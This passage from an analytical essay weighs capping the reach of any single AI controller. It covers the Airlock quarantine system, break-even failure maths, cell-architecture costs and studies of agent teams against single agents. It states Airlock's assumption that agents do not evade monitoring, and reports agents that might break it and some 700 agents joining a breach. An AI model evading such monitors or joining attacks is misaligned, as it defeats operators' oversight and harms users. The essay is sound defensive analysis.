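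In one test, an assistant in a smart home answered questions and controlled a lamp. A planning agent gave it a faulty schedule, and the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, the assistant had typically carried out seven faulty lamp commands, and without intervention it would have carried out 13 more. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of those 13, because the assistant had already read it. Both versions of Airlock prevented all 13. The selective version removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, and most of the assistant's answers still relied on the faulty schedule.

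Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the controls built into Google's A2A, a system for connecting agents, in 42 runs with faulty content.

| Response to the alert | Runs with no faulty protected action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: stop the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: stop every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
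| Airlock: selective version | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The difference between the two versions of Airlock was larger when faults spread aggressively, with full quarantine keeping 54% of the healthy work and the selective version keeping all of it. In another experiment, language models used a shared calendar to plan the use of real meeting rooms. Every model that read a false booking believed it. Without Airlock, the agents then switched lamps wrongly and posted false announcements. With Airlock, they took no wrong protected actions after the alert.

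Airlock lowers expected harm by preventing some of what follows the first fault, not by making that fault less likely. How much it prevents depends on how soon the alert arrives. Nagaraj and Lee's segments limit an outbreak even if nobody notices it, whereas Airlock does nothing until someone or something raises an alarm. Airlock also assumes that agents can't act or communicate outside what it monitors and aren't actively trying to evade it. The agents in the OpenAI tests might have broken both assumptions.

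Limits also have to take effect in time. When Zhan and colleagues delayed Airlock's commands by four seconds, a version that ignored deadlines let a faulty action through in one of 12 runs because the restriction it relied on arrived too late. The full selective version let no faulty actions through.

Airlock also has a shared component, a central coordinator that collects the records from every site. With 63 agents across 63 simulated sites, the coordinator fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. In 21 of the 22 runs in these overload tests, faulty actions occurred after the alert. Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained a fault, so an operator would at least have known to step in. Zhan and colleagues suggest dividing the coordinator's work among several machines in larger systems.

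## What dividing control costs

Most of the calculations so far assume that each of the ten controllers fails as rarely as the single one would. If smaller controllers fail more often, the cap raises expected harm. When harm is proportional to the number of people affected, ten controllers that each fail with a yearly probability q harm an average of 1,000,000 × q users a year, which is more than the single controller would harm if q is above 1%. Even if q stays at 1%, someone who counts only expected harm would reject a cap that has any drawback.

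Convex harm leaves some room. With the earlier formula, in which a failure affecting n users does n¹·² units of damage, a single controller with N users and failure probability p does an expected p × N¹·² units a year. If m controllers divide those users equally, and two rarely fail in the same year, their expected damage is

m × q × (N/m)¹·² = q × N¹·² / m⁰·².

The two arrangements cause equal expected damage when q = p × m⁰·². For ten controllers, that puts q at 1.58%, or about 1.55% after counting the years in which several fail. The cap therefore reduces expected damage if each of the ten fails less than about 1.55 times as often as a single controller would. At that limit, the ten harm 15,500 users a year on average instead of 10,000. If a shared fault with a 0.5% yearly chance can take down all ten, the limit on q drops to about 1.28%.

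### Running ten copies

The clearest published figures on the overhead of cells come from AWS's account of an advertising service that gave each client its own cell. Serving 18 clients in four regions took 181 separate deployments. The processors were busy 3% of the time on average, and the servers used 19% of their memory. Adding a client took about 52 days.

The team then moved its clients into shared accounts, where each client kept its own group of servers but shared network connections and permissions with other clients. Adding a client now takes seven days, with 80% fewer setup steps. Some of that saving came from isolating clients less, so a fault in a shared connection can now affect several of them.

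Kerneltalks' *Cell-Based Architecture on AWS, Part 5*, an engineer's blog post, explains that small cells leave servers idle because each cell needs enough capacity for its own busiest moments. Suppose each of ten groups of users sends an average of 100 requests a second, with a standard deviation of 20, and the operator keeps capacity for three standard deviations above the average. Ten separate controllers then need capacity for 1,600 requests a second. If the groups' busy moments are independent, one controller for all ten needs only about 1,190, because the groups rarely peak together. The gap narrows if the groups are busy at the same time of day.

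The advertising service is an extreme case because it built a cell for every client, however small. A cap of 100,000 users lets the operator fill each cell. According to AWS's guide to cells, a service with 30 servers can divide them among its cells instead of buying more, although it still has to pay for the router and for tools to manage the cells. Some customers will pay extra for their own cell.

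Other companies have saved a lot by merging systems, but their savings don't directly measure what a cap would cost. A food-ordering platform cut its computing costs by up to 64% when it moved to shared infrastructure, according to AWS, which sells that infrastructure. The Stack's *Amazon Prime Video team throws AWS Serverless under a bus* reports that Prime Video cut the infrastructure costs of its video-quality checks by 90%. But Prime Video had divided the work by task, with separate components for different parts of the analysis, whereas a cap divides it by user.

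The break-even calculation can also include the cap's cost in money. If a 100,000-user failure does $2,000 of damage per user, the single controller's expected damage is $31.7 million a year. A cap that costs $2 million then saves money only if the ten controllers' expected damage is below $29.7 million, which requires each to fail less than about 1.46% of the time. Each additional $1 million in cost lowers that limit by roughly 0.05 percentage points.

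### Keeping every controller as good as one

An operator can buy more servers more easily than it can make its controllers reliable. If it runs the same model in all ten controllers, it has to test only that model. If it runs different models to avoid shared flaws, it has to test each one separately, and some will be worse than the best available.

Suppose five of the ten controllers run the best model and fail 1% of the time, while the other five run a weaker model and fail 2%. If harm is convex and failures are independent, the ten still cause about $1.1 million less damage a year than the single controller. That is less than the $2 million the cap costs, so the operator would do better to put everyone on the best model.

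Dividing a fixed testing budget could do more damage than that. If ten different models each get a tenth of the money, the cap still lowers expected damage only if the 90% cut in testing raises each controller's failure rate by less than 55%. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of spending, the cut would raise it from 1% to about 3.2%, well above that limit. Tests that work on any model, such as a standard set of dangerous requests, would reduce the problem because the operator would only have to write them once.

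Repairs take longer when there are many versions. If one team needs a day per controller to fix a flaw in ten different controllers, the average user waits five and a half days instead of one. Identical cells largely avoid this, but Kerneltalks warns that they can become different without anyone noticing, and that each has its own certificates, permissions and network boundaries to update. When the advertising service moved to shared accounts, the time to release a new feature fell from two or three days to one. A safety fix would probably have reached clients faster too.

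Separate controllers may also learn less. The nearest evidence comes from *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes agents that write programs, prove them correct and share what they find. Up to a budget of about 1,200 model calls, giving extra computing to one team of these agents worked better than dividing it between two teams that didn't communicate. For agents that worked through the problem in sequence, a second copy became worthwhile after only about 22 calls. The value of pooling therefore depends on how well a system uses what it shares.

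An operator would avoid most of this loss by letting ten controllers learn from one pool of user data, but bad data in the pool would then reach all ten.

### Teams of agents compared with one

A cap on users may need little coordination, because people served by different chatbots rarely deal with each other. A cap on how many accounts or machines an agent may control may need more, since one job could then require several agents. Researchers have mostly studied this second kind of division.

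The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of task, model and team design. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions and matched amounts of computing. In one team design, agents worked independently and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In the others, a central coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or both.

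| Task | Worst team design, compared with one agent | Best team design, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Teams did well on financial analysis because its parts are separate, so one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps, each depending on the last. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although the third agent could have done all of this alone. Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents.

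Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold with independent agents and 4.4-fold with a central coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination problems caused, which the researchers estimated from the text the agents produced. If they were failure rates, no cap that divided a job in this way could pass the break-even test. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% and centrally coordinated teams 53.7%.

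A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why a coordinator helps. If n agents each do one part of a job, each part goes wrong with probability p, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times p. With ten parts and a 1% error rate, the job fails 9.6% of the time. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to about 2.5%. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents in their main experiments, so under this model the failure rate could at most have quadrupled. This is another reason not to read 17.2 as a ratio of failure rates.

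The independent teams' failure rate was 18% higher than a single agent's. In the running example, this increase would raise each controller's yearly risk from 1% to 1.18%, which is within the limit for moderately convex harm. If harm is proportional, even an 18% increase is too much. Nobody has shown that rare, large failures increase at the same rate as everyday ones.

Coordination also uses a lot of computing. A centrally coordinated team needed 27.7 turns on average to finish a task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. With the same amount of computing, the team completed about a third as many tasks as the single agent. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), computing per agent was lowest when about eight agents built an application together, and rose when more were added.

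### Later tests

Studies published in 2026 have mostly been less favorable to teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found that many had compared a team with a model that answered only once. A fairer comparison is with the same model answering several times and taking a majority vote. When compared with models given more samples or a matching budget, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower. In one of the nine studies, a model answering once was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for five copies that debated and 74.7% for five that only voted.

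In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested teams of AI agents that software had designed automatically. These teams usually did worse than a single model whose final answer was chosen by a vote over five attempts, except on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and they cost up to ten times as much. A team designed by experts, in which ordinary code assigned the work and compared the results, did well on a financial task built to suit division. Poor design therefore explains some of the other teams' losses.

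Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb was that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. Yang and Shi tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), using simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They compared one agent with a team of three, in which one talked to the customer, one read and changed the database, and one advised on company policy.

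The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. Over the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. It also did worse in both cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain. When Yang and Shi removed the team's computing limit in three cases, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as much computing.

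Many of the problems arose when one agent handed work to another. The agent that talked to the customer couldn't see the exact format of the database commands. Only 25% of its instructions to change something went through exactly as written. Of the rest, 13% named a command that didn't exist, 19% mislabelled details, and 41% were refused or redirected by the database agent, with all percentages measured against the total.

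Yang and Shi had planned to fix the team and repeat the experiment if fewer than 90% of orders went through unchanged. They built a fix, which raised the share to 13 of 18 in a small trial, but didn't repeat the full experiment. Their results therefore come from a team whose orders often didn't go through unchanged, and a better-connected team might lose by less.

More important for safety, the team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, even though the policy adviser was there to help catch them. The team also ran out of budget or did nothing more often. A customer whose refund never arrives may be easier to help than one whose booking an agent has deleted, so a count of failed tasks can overstate the harm from dividing control.

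### When one controller has too much to manage

A single controller is sometimes less reliable than divided control. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) studies how to decide which copies of a computer service to repair and when. A single controller has to compare combinations of actions across all the copies. If it can either repair each copy or leave it alone, eight copies give 256 combinations and 50 give more than a quadrillion. In the experiments, planning with a single controller became impractical beyond about eight copies, while the computing needed for divided control grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Divided control also performed better than simpler repair policies in a test with 50 copies.

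That problem has a clear objective and a structure that engineers can divide in advance. Operators who divide a less orderly job may need extra software to manage the parts, and that software can fail too. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the reliability engineer Hochstein argues that unexpected behaviour in complex control systems contributes to the worst failures. He expects companies to let AI agents repair faults without asking, and fears that the agents will make an incident worse before a human gets involved. If an operator lets one such agent repair all ten controllers, a single AI again controls systems that serve a million users.

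### Warnings and smaller prizes

A small failure can prevent a larger one if it leads the operator to a flaw in time. Suppose the ten controllers share a flaw that will make each of them fail at a different point in the year. After the first failure, the operator repairs the other nine in time with probability w. Otherwise all ten fail. If q is the yearly chance that such a flaw exists, expected harm is

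q × [w × 100,000 + (1 − w) × 1,000,000] = 1,000,000 × q × (1 − 0.9w).

If less thorough testing raises q from 1% to 1.2%, expected harm falls below the single controller's 10,000 users a year once w exceeds about 19%. Even someone who counts only expected harm should then favour the cap, as long as the harm it prevents outweighs its other drawbacks. This benefit depends on the flaw causing failures at different times, because a faulty update that breaks all ten controllers overnight gives no warning.

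Operators also have to recognise the warning. Zhan and colleagues recount that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the messages between its agents before the Hugging Face breach, but nobody understood their significance and the run continued. About 700 agents later joined the attack. An operator with ten controllers will see more small failures than an operator with one, so it will have more chances to learn from them but may also come to treat them as routine.

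Attackers gain less from breaking into a smaller controller. Suppose a break-in costs $1 million and each stolen account is worth $5. A controller with a million accounts is worth attacking because it would yield $5 million. If a cap splits those accounts evenly among ten controllers, each would yield only $500,000. The cap deters this attacker if every break-in costs $1 million. But if the first break-in reveals a method that works on the other nine for $50,000 each, breaking into all ten costs $1.45 million and yields $5 million, so the attack is profitable again.

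Kerneltalks notes that a credential stolen from one cell doesn't automatically give access to the others, which supports the case for limiting what an attacker can gain from a single theft. But an operator with ten sets of credentials to protect is also more likely to lose at least one.

### Care when the worst case is smaller

A smaller worst case may make operators less careful, even if they judge the risk correctly. If harm is moderately convex, halving each controller's failure rate prevents $15.8 million of expected damage a year with one controller and $10.2 million with ten. A safety measure that halves the rate and costs $12 million a year would therefore be worth buying with one controller but not with ten.

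The single controller would then harm an average of 5,000 users a year, and the ten together would harm 10,000. The cap still costs less in total, at $22.3 million a year (including $2 million for the cap itself) compared with $27.8 million for the single controller with the safety measure. But twice as many people are harmed, which anyone who thinks harm is proportional should regard as a failure of the cap.

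Limited liability can reverse the effect, so a company that a large failure would bankrupt may take more care under a cap. Suppose the operator is worth $1 billion. A million-user failure would do about $3.2 billion of damage, but the operator can't pay more than it has, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. Under the cap, it can pay for almost every failure in full, so its expected loss rises to about $20 million. Halving the failure rate would save the operator about $10 million a year with the cap, compared with $5 million without it.

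There is little direct evidence on how AI operators respond, and the best example is the sandboxed coding tool described earlier, which can work without asking for approval. But Huang and Zhou also observe that people who see too many approval requests start to click "approve" by reflex. Removing a check that nobody reads reduces safety only slightly. They also warn that tighter limits make an agent less capable, so an operator under pressure to finish more work may loosen the limit after dropping the checks.

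### Two compartments, ten or a hundred

The size of the cap affects both its costs and its benefits. The table assumes moderately convex harm, independent failures, a 1% failure rate for the single controller, and the same annual cost as before for each extra controller, about $222,000.

| Number of controllers | Highest failure rate at which the cap lowers expected damage | Expected damage if each fails 1% of the time | Yearly cost of the extra controllers | Net saving compared with one controller |
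|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15% | $27.6 million | $0.2 million | $3.8 million |
| 10 | 1.55% | $20.3 million | $2.0 million | $9.4 million |
| 100 | 2.05% | $14.2 million | $22.0 million | −$4.5 million |

A hundred controllers do the least damage but cost too much. They would pay for themselves only if each failed less than about 0.70% of the time, which is less often than the single controller fails. With these numbers, the best choice is about 15 controllers, though ten come within $0.4 million of it. The 0.70% limit comes from treating all of a year's failures as one event. It would rise to 2.51% if the failures happened months apart and their damage didn't combine.

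The cost of each extra controller may not be constant. *MonoScale* (2026) describes a system that assigns tasks to a growing pool of agents. Introducing a new agent takes about 50 practice tasks, with four attempts at each, and costs about $19.50. But with hundreds or thousands of agents, the model that assigns tasks could no longer read all their descriptions at once, so the operator would need another layer of software to choose among the agents.

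Each controller may also become less reliable as the number of controllers grows. Ignoring years with several failures, the formula at the start of this section implies that no cap lowers expected damage if every doubling of the number of controllers raises each one's failure rate by 15% or more. Operators couldn't detect a change that small by counting large failures. Distinguishing a 1.15% yearly rate from 1% with ordinary statistical confidence would take roughly 75,000 controller-years of records for each arrangement. Operators would have to judge from everyday errors instead, and assume that rare disasters follow the same pattern.
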